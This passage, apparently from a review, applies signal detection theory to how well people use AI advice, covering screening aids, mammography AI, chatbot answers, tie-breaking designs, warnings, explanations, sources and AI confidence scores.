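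The students who judged the length of bars in Wiczorek and Meyer's study show the same gap more clearly. Those who had the better aid and got feedback shifted their criterion by 1.1 and 1.2, almost exactly the best amount (1.23). If each of them had done so consistently and had judged the bars as well as they did alone, their d′ would have been about 2.8, but it was 2.48. Without feedback, the shifts were 0.8 and 0.6, which should still have produced a d′ of nearly 2.7, but it was 2.00. Some of the shortfall is again due to averaging, because the students differed a good deal in how far they shifted. But getting people to shift their criterion by the right amount on average would not be enough to make them use an aid well.

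### Why do people fall short?

The most familiar explanation is that people see an aid make a mistake, stop trusting it and go back to their own judgment. Distrust probably plays some part, but trust was only weakly related to reliance in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, and the participants in the dot experiments underused the aid even though they knew exactly how reliable it was. Distrust also can't explain why people follow poor aids too much, as the students in Meyer's 2001 experiment did with uninformative warnings.

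Sluggish adjustment accounts for both errors. Even without an aid, people move their criterion too little when base rates or costs change, a habit researchers call "sluggish beta". An aid's message is in effect a new base rate for the case at hand, so it is unsurprising that people adjust too little to it as well. If they also give any advice some weight by default, they will follow useless aids too much and excellent ones too little. This explanation has the best support, although it describes the pattern better than it explains it, and Tikhomirov and colleagues' results show that it is incomplete.

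The pattern has exceptions. In a 1974 experiment by Ingleby, which Meyer and Kuchar summarise, people listened for a sound while a visual cue indicated whether it was likely to be there. They generally gave the cue too little weight. But when the cue was highly reliable, they seemed to pay less attention to the sound and rely on the cue, although the sound was still easier to detect. A very good aid may therefore change how people look or listen as well as where they set their criterion.

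The arithmetic is probably not the main obstacle to using an aid well. To weight graded evidence ideally, users would need to know their own sensitivity and the aid's, and then calculate an average on every trial. But giving their own evidence and the aid's equal weight would raise the screener's d′ to 3.46, almost as high as the ideal 3.55. Bartlett and McCarley suspect that participants ignored the numbers to save effort, accepting some extra mistakes. The points in the third experiment did not clearly change this, though a few points are a weaker incentive than the consequences of missing a weapon.

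Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat an aid as a teammate. They point to a study of human advisers in which experts accepted about 20% of the advice novices gave them, and novices accepted no more than 40% of the advice they received. The idea would also be consistent with people deferring completely to the aid on some trials, since teammates can share a job by taking turns. But it is still a conjecture, because Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment didn't vary who was responsible for the decision.

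Shared evidence affects the benchmark for best use itself. In the table of strategies, the figures for both kinds of weighting, for the best contingent criterion and for saying yes if either party does so assume that the user and the aid make independent mistakes. (The other three figures would be the same if their mistakes overlapped.) When their evidence overlaps, even a perfect user gains less, so a comparison with ideal weighting or the best contingent criterion makes people look less efficient than they are. If ρ is the correlation between their evidence among cases of the same kind, the best possible weighting of graded evidence gives

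aided d′ = √[(d′user² + d′aid² − 2ρ × d′user × d′aid) / (1 − ρ²)]

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between human and machine classifiers, compared with about 0.7 between two people. If the screener and program had a correlation of 0.4, the best possible d′ would fall from 3.55 to 3.10, only slightly above the program's own 3.0. At a correlation of 0.63, the screener would add nothing to the program's performance.

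Overlap between the aid's evidence and the person's own can't explain the shortfall in the dot experiments, because the researchers generated the aid's evidence independently of how each image looked. Suspicion of an overlap probably doesn't explain it either. *Majority rules*, a review of how people combine several opinions, finds that they consistently fail to allow for correlations between their informants. This should make them follow an aid too readily when its evidence duplicates their own, but most participants in the dot experiments followed a good aid too little. Aids used at work often analyse the same image or readings as their users, so the benchmark for best use may be too high for them. Researchers would need to measure how often a radiologist or screener makes the same mistakes as the aid before concluding that the person makes too little use of its advice.

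## How well do people tell right AI advice from wrong?

People who get advice from real AI systems usually tell right advice from wrong only a little better than chance, but they do better on subjects they know. The largest body of evidence is the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, which cover about 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Four datasets are medical, two on skin cancer and two on growths seen during colonoscopy. In the others, people looked for deepfake videos, false headlines and fake hotel reviews, sorted beer and book reviews into positive and negative, and predicted whether police would arrest an offender again. Most of the AI systems were classifiers built for a single task, but ChatGPT 3.5 judged the headlines.

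### When person and AI disagree

People's own answers differed from the AI's in 34 of every 100 cases. The AI was right in 21 of those cases and wrong in 13. On average, people switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of the cases where it was wrong. These averages give a d′ of 0.43 and a c of +0.63. Someone with that d′ who saw one right and one wrong piece of advice side by side would pick the right one about 62% of the time.

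The people who rejected 80% of the wrong advice also rejected 66% of the right advice, so most of their success with wrong advice came from a general reluctance to change their minds. This reluctance made them less accurate, because when they disagreed with the AI, it was right more often than not. If both kinds of error are equally bad, β* is 13/21, and the best criterion for a d′ of 0.43 is −1.12. People with that criterion would accept 91% of the right advice and 82% of the wrong advice.

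These figures cover only cases where the person and the AI disagree. If people always keep their answer when the AI agrees with it, they end up with the AI's answer in 82% of all cases where the AI is right and 55% where it is wrong. That gives a d′ of about 0.8, which is the figure to compare with studies that count every case.

### Two tasks with opposite problems

Berger and colleagues use a formula to predict how often a person with advice will be right. As before, p is the AI's accuracy, and H and F are the shares of right and wrong advice that the person accepts, but now counting only disagreements. If q is the person's accuracy without advice, then

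final accuracy = q × p + q × (1 − p) × (1 − F) + (1 − q) × p × H

The term q × p covers cases where both are right and the person has no reason to change. The middle term covers cases where the person is right, the AI is wrong, and the person rejects its advice. The last term covers cases where the person is wrong, the AI is right, and the person accepts its advice. If both are wrong and there are only two possible answers, they agree on the wrong one, so nothing prompts a correction. The formula assumes that the person and the AI make mistakes independently of each other.

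With the hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone only 51%. The formula implies that the AI would be right in about 43 of every 49 disagreements, so accepting more of its advice would very likely make people more accurate. Even someone who could not tell right advice from wrong would raise their accuracy from 51% to 69% by accepting half of it at random, and to 87% by accepting all of it.

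On the book reviews, people alone were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so accepting all of the AI's advice would have lowered people's accuracy. Their criterion was already close to neutral, about where it should be. If their d′ were 1, moving from a neutral criterion to the best one would raise their accuracy only from 90.6% to 90.9%, while raising d′ to 2 would take it to 94.2%. Encouraging people to trust the AI more would help them with the hotel reviews but harm them with the book reviews.

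### Asking a second person instead

Berger and colleagues propose a method, the hybrid confirmation tree, in which no one has to judge advice. A person and an AI assess the same case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also works without advice, breaks the tie.

They simulated the method by pairing up unaided judgments from the ten datasets. It beat giving people advice in every dataset, by 0.2 percentage points (beer reviews) to 6.6 points (hotel reviews), and by about 4.5 points overall. The simulation doesn't show whether real tie-breakers would behave differently if they knew that a colleague and an AI had disagreed.

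The table compares ways of settling the 34 disagreements in every 100 cases. For the tie-breaker, "accepting" advice means independently giving the same answer as the AI. The best-criterion row assumes people keep their d′ of 0.43.

| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | d′ | c | Disagreements settled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with advice | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | +0.63 | 17.5 |
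| Tie-breaker | 71% | 53% | 0.48 | −0.31 | 21.0 |
| People with advice, best criterion | 91% | 82% | 0.43 | −1.12 | 21.5 |
| Always following the AI | 100% | 100% | – | – | 21.0 |

Berger and colleagues argue that tie-breaking has an advantage because people who get advice can't tell right advice from wrong well enough and don't take enough of it. On these averages, taking too little advice accounts for nearly all of the advantage. The tie-breakers are hardly better than people with advice at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, but they side with the AI far more often. Averaging over such different tasks can distort d′, and in the book reviews discrimination clearly was the problem. In the typical case, though, people with advice could have matched the tie-breakers by accepting more of it, without a second person.

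The tie-breakers' d′ is low because people and AI systems find some of the same cases hard. If their mistakes had been independent, d′ would have been about 1.0, as it would have been for people's first answers.

Adding the cases where person and AI agree, tie-breaking gives the right answer about 77% of the time, the same as the AI alone. Its main benefit, on average, is therefore that people can take part in every decision without losing the AI's accuracy. (In datasets where people with advice already did better than the AI, tie-breaking did better still.)

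Tie-breakers accept about 7.8 more of the AI's right answers per 100 cases than people who get advice do, but also about 4.3 more of its wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer is more than about 1.8 times as bad as rejecting a right one, it is better to be as stubborn as the people who get advice.

The method needs a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. It therefore takes up to 50% more human work than giving advice to one person, which makes comparing the two somewhat unequal. Hospitals could limit the cost by having trainees judge first and senior doctors break ties. In the datasets where this could be tested, the weakest third of participants did 17 points better with a tie-breaker from the top third than with AI advice. But participants at every level did one to three points worse with a tie-breaker from the weakest third.

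When people perform near chance, the tie-breaker is little better than a coin flip. For the hotel reviews, the formula predicts 69% accuracy for tie-breaking, far below the AI's 87%. In one version of that study, people who saw the AI's answer and a statement of its accuracy beat the tie-break method by six points, probably by accepting more advice.

Berger and colleagues' signal detection model correctly predicted whether advice or tie-breaking would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons. These include versions in which the AI explained its answers, which produced no clear overall change in d′ or c. However, tie-breaking did better in most of the comparisons, so a rule that always picked it would have been right about as often as the model. The model's values of H and F also come from the same data as the results it predicts. The results therefore support the model more as an explanation of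 why advice falls short in each task than as a way to forecast what would happen in a new one.

### Marks on mammograms and X-ray images

The pooled studies mostly gave people a single answer about each case, whereas computer-aided detection marks a suspicious place on an image. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) trained students to look for cancers in mammograms. Each student judged 1,000 images in each of two conditions, and 100 of these images contained a cancer. A red box correctly marked the cancer on 60 of the 100, appeared in the wrong place on 20, and was absent from the other 20. Boxes also appeared on 225 of the 900 healthy images.

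Only 60 of the 305 boxes (20%) were in the right place, while 97% of the images without a box were healthy. The students' criterion for reporting a cancer was strictest when there was no box, looser when a box was in the wrong place, and loosest when it was in the right place. Their caution without a box was reasonable, since a cancer was unlikely, but it also led them to miss the most cancers on those images.

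Sensitivity was highest with correct boxes, lower with none, and lowest with incorrect ones. But a student who couldn't tell correct boxes from incorrect ones, and who looked wherever the box was and tended to say yes, would also do best when the box was correct. Comparing d′ on correctly and incorrectly marked images shows how strongly people follow the marks. Measuring their ability to check the marks would require comparing how often they accept correct and incorrect ones.

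Kunar also varied when the boxes appeared. When students saw the boxes immediately, they missed 29% of cancers. When the same students judged each image before seeing the box, they missed 21%, with no significant change in false alarms. But with correct boxes, they missed more cancers when the box came later (11% compared with 6%), perhaps because they were defending their first answer. In a separate experiment with optional boxes, students asked to see them on only 34% of images.

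Seeing the box later made the students' criterion more lenient without changing their overall d′. Kunar finds this puzzling, because a more lenient criterion should also have produced more false alarms. The scoring may partly explain the result, because students reported only whether a cancer was present. A student who trusted a misplaced box still scored a hit if there was a cancer elsewhere in the image. Asking students to point to the cancer would have removed this problem.

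A baggage-screening study gives a similar reason to be careful with aided d′. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), 18 graduate students searched simulated subway baggage for guns, knives and scissors. Each student knew whether their aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Thirty percent of the bags contained a prohibited item.

| Aid's accuracy | d′ of the aid alone | d′ of student with a "danger" or "safe" message |
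|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.05 | about 1.8 |
| 80% | 1.68 | about 2.4 |
| 90% | 2.56 | about 2.8 |

The students did better than every aid, but by less as the aid got better. Zhou didn't measure how well they did alone, so we can't tell how efficiently they used the advice. Meyer and Kuchar's formula implies that even if the students had used the aid perfectly, they would have needed an unaided d′ of roughly 1.6 to 1.9 to get these results. Students with that d′ would have detected many items whether or not they could judge the aid.

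Zhou also tested a version with two extra messages, "warning" and "possible safe", for doubtful cases. With the most accurate aid, students who saw these graded messages had a d′ of 1.87, well below the aid's own 2.56. Yet the confident messages covered 84 of every 100 bags and were correct for 80 of them, so the students could have followed those messages and concentrated on the other 16 bags. Perhaps the doubtful messages made the students question the confident ones. With six students per group, though, a few unusual people could have produced the result. Zhou also excluded a participant for being less accurate than the aid, which removes the kind of person who uses good advice badly.

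### What the Swedish mammography trial measures

The best evidence that AI can improve detection in practice comes from a randomised trial with about 106,000 women in Sweden (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), specificity (the correct-rejection rate) was 98.5% in both groups, so the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both.

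These rates correspond to a d′ of 2.81 without AI and 3.03 with it. The criterion also became slightly more lenient, falling from +0.77 to +0.66. If only the criterion had changed, detecting 80.5% of cancers would have raised the false-alarm rate to about 2.6%, or 11 more false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women. A greater readiness to call women back therefore can't explain the gain in sensitivity that the trial found.

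That gain was measured for the whole workflow. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the software sent low-risk and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and also gave the radiologists decision support. The detection and false-alarm rates don't show how often radiologists accepted correct or incorrect marks. Radiologists could raise the workflow's d′ by calling back more of the women the software rated high-risk and fewer of the others, even if they couldn't tell which ratings were wrong.

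Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, hid the AI's results from the two radiologists who read each mammogram. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had selected it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional reading. Like tie-breaking, this method combines independent judgments first, and people resolve the differences afterwards.

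### Answers from chatbots

Chatbots write fluent answers on almost any subject, including ones their users know little about. If checking an answer depends mainly on what the user knows, people should often be poor at spotting chatbot errors, and studies generally find that they are.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 122 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answers were right. Each participant got 40 questions, drawn from academic tests or trivia, and saw the model's answer and explanation for each. The models were right on 50% to 63% of the questions in the pool. Participants distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. In the equal-variance model, that is a d′ of 0.3 to 0.4.

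The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers, which participants couldn't see, separated right answers from wrong ones much better. The areas under the ROC curve were 0.75 to 0.78, equivalent to a d′ of 0.9 to 1.1. These probabilities contained information about likely mistakes that was missing from the models' explanations.

In the academic tests, participants also chose their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they overruled the model, they were slightly less accurate than it was, getting 33% of those questions right compared with the model's 39%.

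The models in this study, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, are now old. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used a newer reasoning model, DeepSeek R1. They showed high school graduates problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, half with right AI answers and half with wrong ones. Participants who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of right answers and 54.2% of wrong ones, a d′ of 0.16. This group had only 25 people, who each judged eight problems, so its true d′ could easily be zero.

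The researchers deliberately chose problems that most participants couldn't solve. Participants who said they knew the answer to a problem immediately judged the AI correctly 80% of the time. Those who said they might solve it with more time or couldn't solve it were right only 47% of the time. This is what one would expect if people check AI answers mainly against their own knowledge.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference using conversations. Students first answered two-choice questions about science, logic and probability and rated their confidence. They then discussed some of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue as persuasively as possible for either the right or the wrong answer. The table includes only conversations in which the model argued against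 the student's first answer. For confident students, it includes only their first conversation, before they had any experience of the model.

| | Accepts right answer | Accepts wrong answer | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident in their own answer | 84% | 57% | 0.82 | −0.59 |
| Unsure of their own answer | 76% | 82% | −0.21 | −0.81 |

When students were unsure, they accepted slightly more wrong answers than right ones, but the difference was not statistically significant, so their d′ was effectively zero. When they were confident, they could somewhat tell right answers from wrong ones, but they still gave up more than half of their correct answers when shown the model's arguments against them.

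These students were much more willing to accept advice than the people in Berger and colleagues' datasets, whose c for disagreements was +0.63. The difference may come from the conversation. In a later experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who had been confidently right switched to the wrong answer 42% of the time after a conversation and 17% of the time after a one-line hint. But the model in these experiments was trying to persuade, and people often get the questions wrong. An ordinary chatbot that makes a mistake might be less convincing.

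Judging whether an adviser is reliable is a different skill from judging whether a particular answer is right. Some of Jones and colleagues' students learned the correct answer after each conversation. After four conversations, they followed the advice 95% of the time if the model had always been right and 61% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. In all these groups, the model's final answer was right for about half of the students, so its record did not predict whether that answer was right. Feedback changed how readily students accepted each model's advice, but they still could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones on the final question.

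In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, participants who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A more lenient criterion, meaning a greater readiness to accept the chatbot's answers, would produce both results even if these participants were just as able as others to spot errors.

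People may also check AI advice less when it is wrong. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants answered 67% of questions correctly when a chatbot's answer was right and 25% when it was wrong. When it was wrong, they were slightly more confident, spent less time on the question (63 seconds compared with 71) and asked fewer follow-up questions. The wrong answers may have matched participants' own mistaken intuitions. If so, participants had no reason to be suspicious, and checking the answers more carefully against their own beliefs would not have helped.

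A model's own confidence is an imperfect guide to its errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews tests on factual questions and finds areas under the ROC curve mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, or a d′ of about 0.7 to 1.5. Steyvers and colleagues' participants scored well below this range when they judged answers by reading them. Seeing the model's confidence would help users decide which answers to doubt, but it would fall far short of letting them catch every mistake.

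## What helps people spot wrong advice, and what only changes how readily they accept it?

Most attempts to stop people from accepting wrong AI advice either make them accept less advice, right or wrong, or have no clear effect. People have become better at telling right advice from wrong mainly when they got extra evidence about the particular answer, such as a source to check or a confidence score that is lower when the AI is wrong.

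As the earlier example of the two warned teams showed, people may accept less wrong advice because they are more reluctant to accept any advice or because their d′ is higher. To tell which, researchers also need to know how often people accept right advice.

### Warnings and disclaimers

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested whether telling people to be sceptical helps. In four experiments, 131 people first sorted 216 images alone. Some sorted abstract shapes into two types, and others sorted pictures as real or AI-generated. In a second session on a later day, they received advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks, and then 90% again.

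All participants read that the AI was very good but made some errors. The sceptical group also read that human intuition is useful for spotting these errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

Both groups sorted images better with advice than without it. d′ rose by 0.85 in the sceptical group and by 0.89 in the other, though some of this improvement may come from practice, since nobody did the second session without advice. The sceptical group gained 0.13 less from correct advice. It also lost about 0.07 less from wrong advice, but that difference could easily be chance.

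The paper's acceptance rates also give a d′ and a criterion for checking the advice:

| Instruction | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 85.9% | 46.0% | 1.17 | −0.49 |
| Sceptical | 85.1% | 44.2% | 1.19 | −0.45 |

The instruction barely moved either quantity. When the advice contradicted a participant's answer from the first session, both groups switched to it about 74% of the time if it was right and 34% to 35% of the time if it was wrong. (These rates come from the paper's breakdown by group. Its overall table appears to have the columns for switching and not switching swapped.)

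A more effective warning could have made these participants perform worse. Over the whole session, the advice was right 80% of the time. With a d′ of 1.2 and both kinds of error equally bad, the best criterion is about −1.2, so participants were already accepting advice too rarely. More caution would have helped only during the stretch of poor advice, and they had no warning of when that would come.

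Participants reported less trust once the advice had become clearly unreliable, and their trust had not recovered by the end. But their d′ for sorting, which had fallen from 2.0 to about 1.35, returned to 2.0 as soon as the advice improved. A designer who had measured only trust would have wrongly expected a lasting change in performance. Participants who reported more trust did, however, gain more from correct advice and lose more from wrong advice (correlations of 0.38 and −0.39), as one would expect if they were simply more willing to accept it.

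A single instruction is easy to forget, so a warning beside every answer might work better. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested this with about 400 people, who answered questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities in pictures. They gave their own answer first, then saw advice from a language model. The advice was right half the time. For one group, it always ended with a reminder to verify it. Another group saw the model's less probable words highlighted in red or pink. A third group got an argument that implied the answer without stating it.

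On the law school questions, the reminder reduced both overreliance and underreliance, so d′ rose. The other two changes mostly made people accept less advice, whether it was right or wrong. None of the three improved people's use of advice in the estimation task. Each person answered only two questions of each kind, so the reminder's effect needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

The study's main measure was the acceptance rate for right advice divided by the rate for wrong advice. This ratio can improve just because people become more reluctant to accept any advice. Someone with a d′ of 1 and a neutral criterion accepts 69% of right advice and 31% of wrong advice, a ratio of 2.2. If their criterion rises to +1, they accept 31% and 7%, and the ratio doubles to 4.6 although they are no better at telling the two apart. The reminder's success doesn't depend on this effect, because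 people accepted less wrong advice and also rejected less right advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review that covers the experiment, adds that people in some groups became more confident after relying on the advice badly.

### Explanations and sources

An explanation could help people check an answer by revealing bad reasoning, or it could just make the answer more persuasive. Berger and colleagues pooled datasets that include 16 conditions with explanations or similar additions, covering 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people. They found no clear overall pattern in d′ or c across these conditions.

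The 16 conditions come from only four datasets and have little in common, so this doesn't show that explanations have no effect. Some conditions highlighted the words that most influenced the AI, and two used phrases that a human expert had picked out. Three showed an explanation without the AI's answer, so participants had no stated advice to accept. Another added only a statement of the AI's accuracy.

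The results are clearer for the hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone were close to chance. Comparing each condition with the same tie-break results implies that people were about 11 percentage points more accurate when they saw the AI's answer with a heatmap of influential words than when they saw the answer alone. A heatmap that marked words at random still produced a gain of roughly seven points. Random marks can't help anyone recognise a wrong answer, so most of the benefit probably came from people accepting more advice. A plain statement of the AI's accuracy produced a larger gain of about 13 points.

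A more controlled experiment separates the two effects. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person saw eight answers from a fictional chatbot. Half the answers were wrong, half came with an explanation, and half came with three links to sources, in every combination. The last two columns are calculated from the acceptance rates.

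| What came with the answer | Accepts right answer | Accepts wrong answer | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | +0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | +0.10 | −0.79 |

Explanations mainly made people readier to accept advice. The small rise in d′ could easily be due to chance. Sources raised d′ by about 0.5 when there was no explanation and left the criterion almost unchanged.

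The negative values of d′ arose because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible than the right ones. Sources improved people's performance only from worse than chance to slightly better than chance. They might help less on questions where people's own knowledge is already a good guide.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link, and participants clicked in only about 28% of the cases where sources came without an explanation. If the links helped only those who opened them, acceptance of wrong answers would have had to fall by about 36 points in the cases where people clicked to produce the overall drop of 10 points. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Links that are broken or don't support the answer would give people less evidence for judging it, but might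 still make it look more credible.

Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with such contradictions, compared with 83% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. A visible flaw in an explanation can therefore help people catch an error. But only three questions had contradictory explanations, so the difference may partly reflect those questions.

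### Recommendations or tools for weighing evidence

A more radical change is to withhold the AI's answer and give people tools for examining the evidence. Benk and Miller tested this with five groups in their word-puzzle experiment. One group worked without AI. Three groups saw a recommendation. One of these saw it alone, another saw it with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and the third also had tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group had tools but no recommendation.

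The groups didn't differ reliably in accuracy or d′. Compared with the group without AI, the evidence threshold, c, was lower by 0.19 with a plain recommendation, 0.34 with an explanation added and 0.21 with exploration tools added. It was 0.09 lower with tools alone, which could be chance. Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a "hidden bias" because accuracy scores don't reveal it.

But this criterion measures how readily people say a theme is present, not how readily they accept advice. Copying the AI brings a person's criterion closer to the AI's. If GPT-4 reported themes more readily than people did, anyone who followed it would also report them more readily, even if they followed it only when they had good reason to. Testing whether recommendations made people too accepting would require comparing how often they accepted right and wrong ones.

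A lower criterion can also improve accuracy. The baseline criterion in Benk and Miller's analysis was +1.16, so people were very reluctant to report a theme. If half of the puzzles had a theme, and misses and false alarms were equally bad, people should have been much less reluctant. In that case, lowering c from 1.16 to 0.82 would raise accuracy from 60% to 64% for someone with a d′ of 1.

The lack of a difference in d′ is weak evidence that sensitivity was the same across groups. Each person judged only 20 puzzles, ten of them in a training phase, and each group had about 58 people. The estimated shifts in c have a standard error of 0.06. Since d′ is the difference between two z values and c is half their sum, the standard error for d′ should be about twice as large, or 0.12. The experiment could therefore detect a shift of 0.19 in the criterion but could easily miss a change of 0.2 in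 sensitivity. Sensitivity improved most between training and test in the group with tools alone, which is a reason to repeat the experiment with more puzzles. Using the tools without a recommendation also took longer, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 for people with a plain recommendation.

### When to show the advice

Seeing advice first may anchor people to it, so some designers ask users for their own judgment before showing them the AI's. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions of this approach. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from a real face-recognition model that judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly.

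In the first experiment, 80 people either saw the model's answer alongside the photographs or could request it by pressing a key. Those who could request it did so on only 27% of pairs. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. People with optional advice did slightly worse when the model was right and seemed to do better when it was wrong, which is consistent with their being more reluctant to follow it.

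In another experiment, 86 people gave their own answer first, saw the model's only if it was different, and could then change theirs. The same people also judged other pairs with the model's answer visible from the start. The table counts all pairs, including those where the model's answer stayed hidden because it matched the person's.

| | Agrees with right answer | Agrees with wrong answer | d′ | c | Correct decisions |
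|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, before any advice | 89% | 26% | 1.90 | −0.30 | 88% |
| Model's answer visible from the start | 94% | 28% | 2.13 | −0.49 | 92% |
| Model's answer shown after a disagreement | 96% | 38% | 2.03 | −0.70 | 93% |

Sensitivity stayed at about 2, while the criterion became steadily more accepting. Kokje and colleagues describe people as more sceptical when they saw advice only after disagreeing with the model. This is true of the advice they saw, since they adopted the model's answer in 59% of disagreements where it was right and 16% where it was wrong. But Kokje and colleagues also point out that someone who makes the same mistake as the model is never prompted to reconsider. Counting those cases, people agreed with more of the model's wrong answers than when they saw every answer from the start.

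If both kinds of error are equally bad, the more accepting criterion is better. With a d′ of 2 and a model this accurate, the best criterion is about −1.2, so people would have made fewer errors by accepting the model's answers even more often. At a border, where a wrong match could let an impostor through, showing the model's answer from the start might be safer.

These participants were much better at judging advice than people in the pooled datasets, with a d′ of 1.2 compared with 0.43 for disagreements alone. They were good at matching faces themselves and shared few of the model's mistakes, which is when signal detection theory predicts that people will catch errors.

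The experiment can't rule out that timing affects d′. Each person saw only three wrong answers per condition, and the experiment included only nine pairs that the model got wrong. Even if every decision were independent, the difference in d′ between the two ways of showing advice would be uncertain by about ±0.25.

### How an AI's confidence can help

An AI's confidence can help people spot its mistakes if that confidence is lower when the AI is wrong. Metacognitive sensitivity is the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It differs from calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. An AI that is right 66% of the time and always reports 66% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help people decide which answers to reject.

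Li and Steyvers model AI confidence, expressed as log odds, with two normal curves, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. If the distance between their means is m standard deviations, the area under the ROC curve is Φ(m/√2).

Suppose that the AI is right with probability p and the person, working alone, with probability q. The person does best by following the AI whenever its confidence makes its answer more likely to be right than their own. This puts the cut-off at a distance

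k = [ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p))] / m

from the midpoint between the curves. A better AI lowers the cut-off, and a better person raises it. The person follows a share H = Φ(m/2 − k) of the AI's right answers and a share F = Φ(−m/2 − k) of its wrong ones, so

final accuracy = p × H + q × [p × (1 − H) + (1 − p) × (1 − F)]

The first term covers cases where the person follows the AI and it is right. The bracket is the share of cases where the person keeps their own answer, and q is the proportion of those they get right. The formula assumes that the person knows how reliable each confidence level is, and that they are just as likely to be right when the AI is wrong as when it is right.

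Li and Steyvers tested the idea with 110 people who watched moving dots and judged which of four colours was most common. Each person worked with one of five simulated AIs. Participants answered, rated their confidence, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise their answer. They learned the correct answer after each of the 100 trials. The predictions in the table come from the formula, with q set to 55%, the average accuracy of people working alone.

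| AI's accuracy | Area under the ROC curve for its confidence | Predicted accuracy with AI | Observed accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

People made good use of the confidence scores, though they fell a few points short of the simple formula's predictions when the scores were informative and the AI was right 66% of the time. They could slightly exceed the predictions because the formula ignores that people also knew which of their own answers were shaky. The AI that was right only 55% of the time helped more than the three 66% AIs with less informative confidence scores. It was wrong more often, but people could tell from its low confidence when to use their own judgment.

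That works only if their own judgment is accurate enough. By the formula, people do better with the 55% accurate AI (area 0.99) than with the 66% accurate AI (area 0.89) only if they would be right more than about 45% of the time alone. Someone who guesses among the four colours does better with the more accurate AI, reaching a final accuracy of 68% compared with 64%.

Designers may rarely face this choice, because more accurate models also tend to have more informative confidence. Across 102 versions of older open language models on a reading test, Li and Steyvers found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and the informativeness of confidence. Researchers can use meta-d′ to compare models that differ in accuracy. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) defines meta-d′ as the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. Dividing it by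 the model's actual d′ measures how efficiently the model's confidence reflects the evidence behind its answers.

Some language models' confidence is now quite a good guide to whether their answers are right. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.876 for one model, equivalent to a d′ of about 1.6, although the estimate is rough because the model made so few errors. Confidence was still higher for right answers after controlling for the strength of the evidence in each case.

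People don't always use such information when they get it. In the dot-colour experiments described earlier, showing people numbers for the strength of the aid's evidence made no measurable difference. That aid was right 93% of the time, so there were few errors for the numbers to help people spot, whereas Li and Steyvers's AIs were wrong in at least a third of cases. Li and Steyvers's participants also rated their own confidence on the same scale as the AI's, which may have made the two easier to compare. Neither set of experiments tested whether these differences explain the results.

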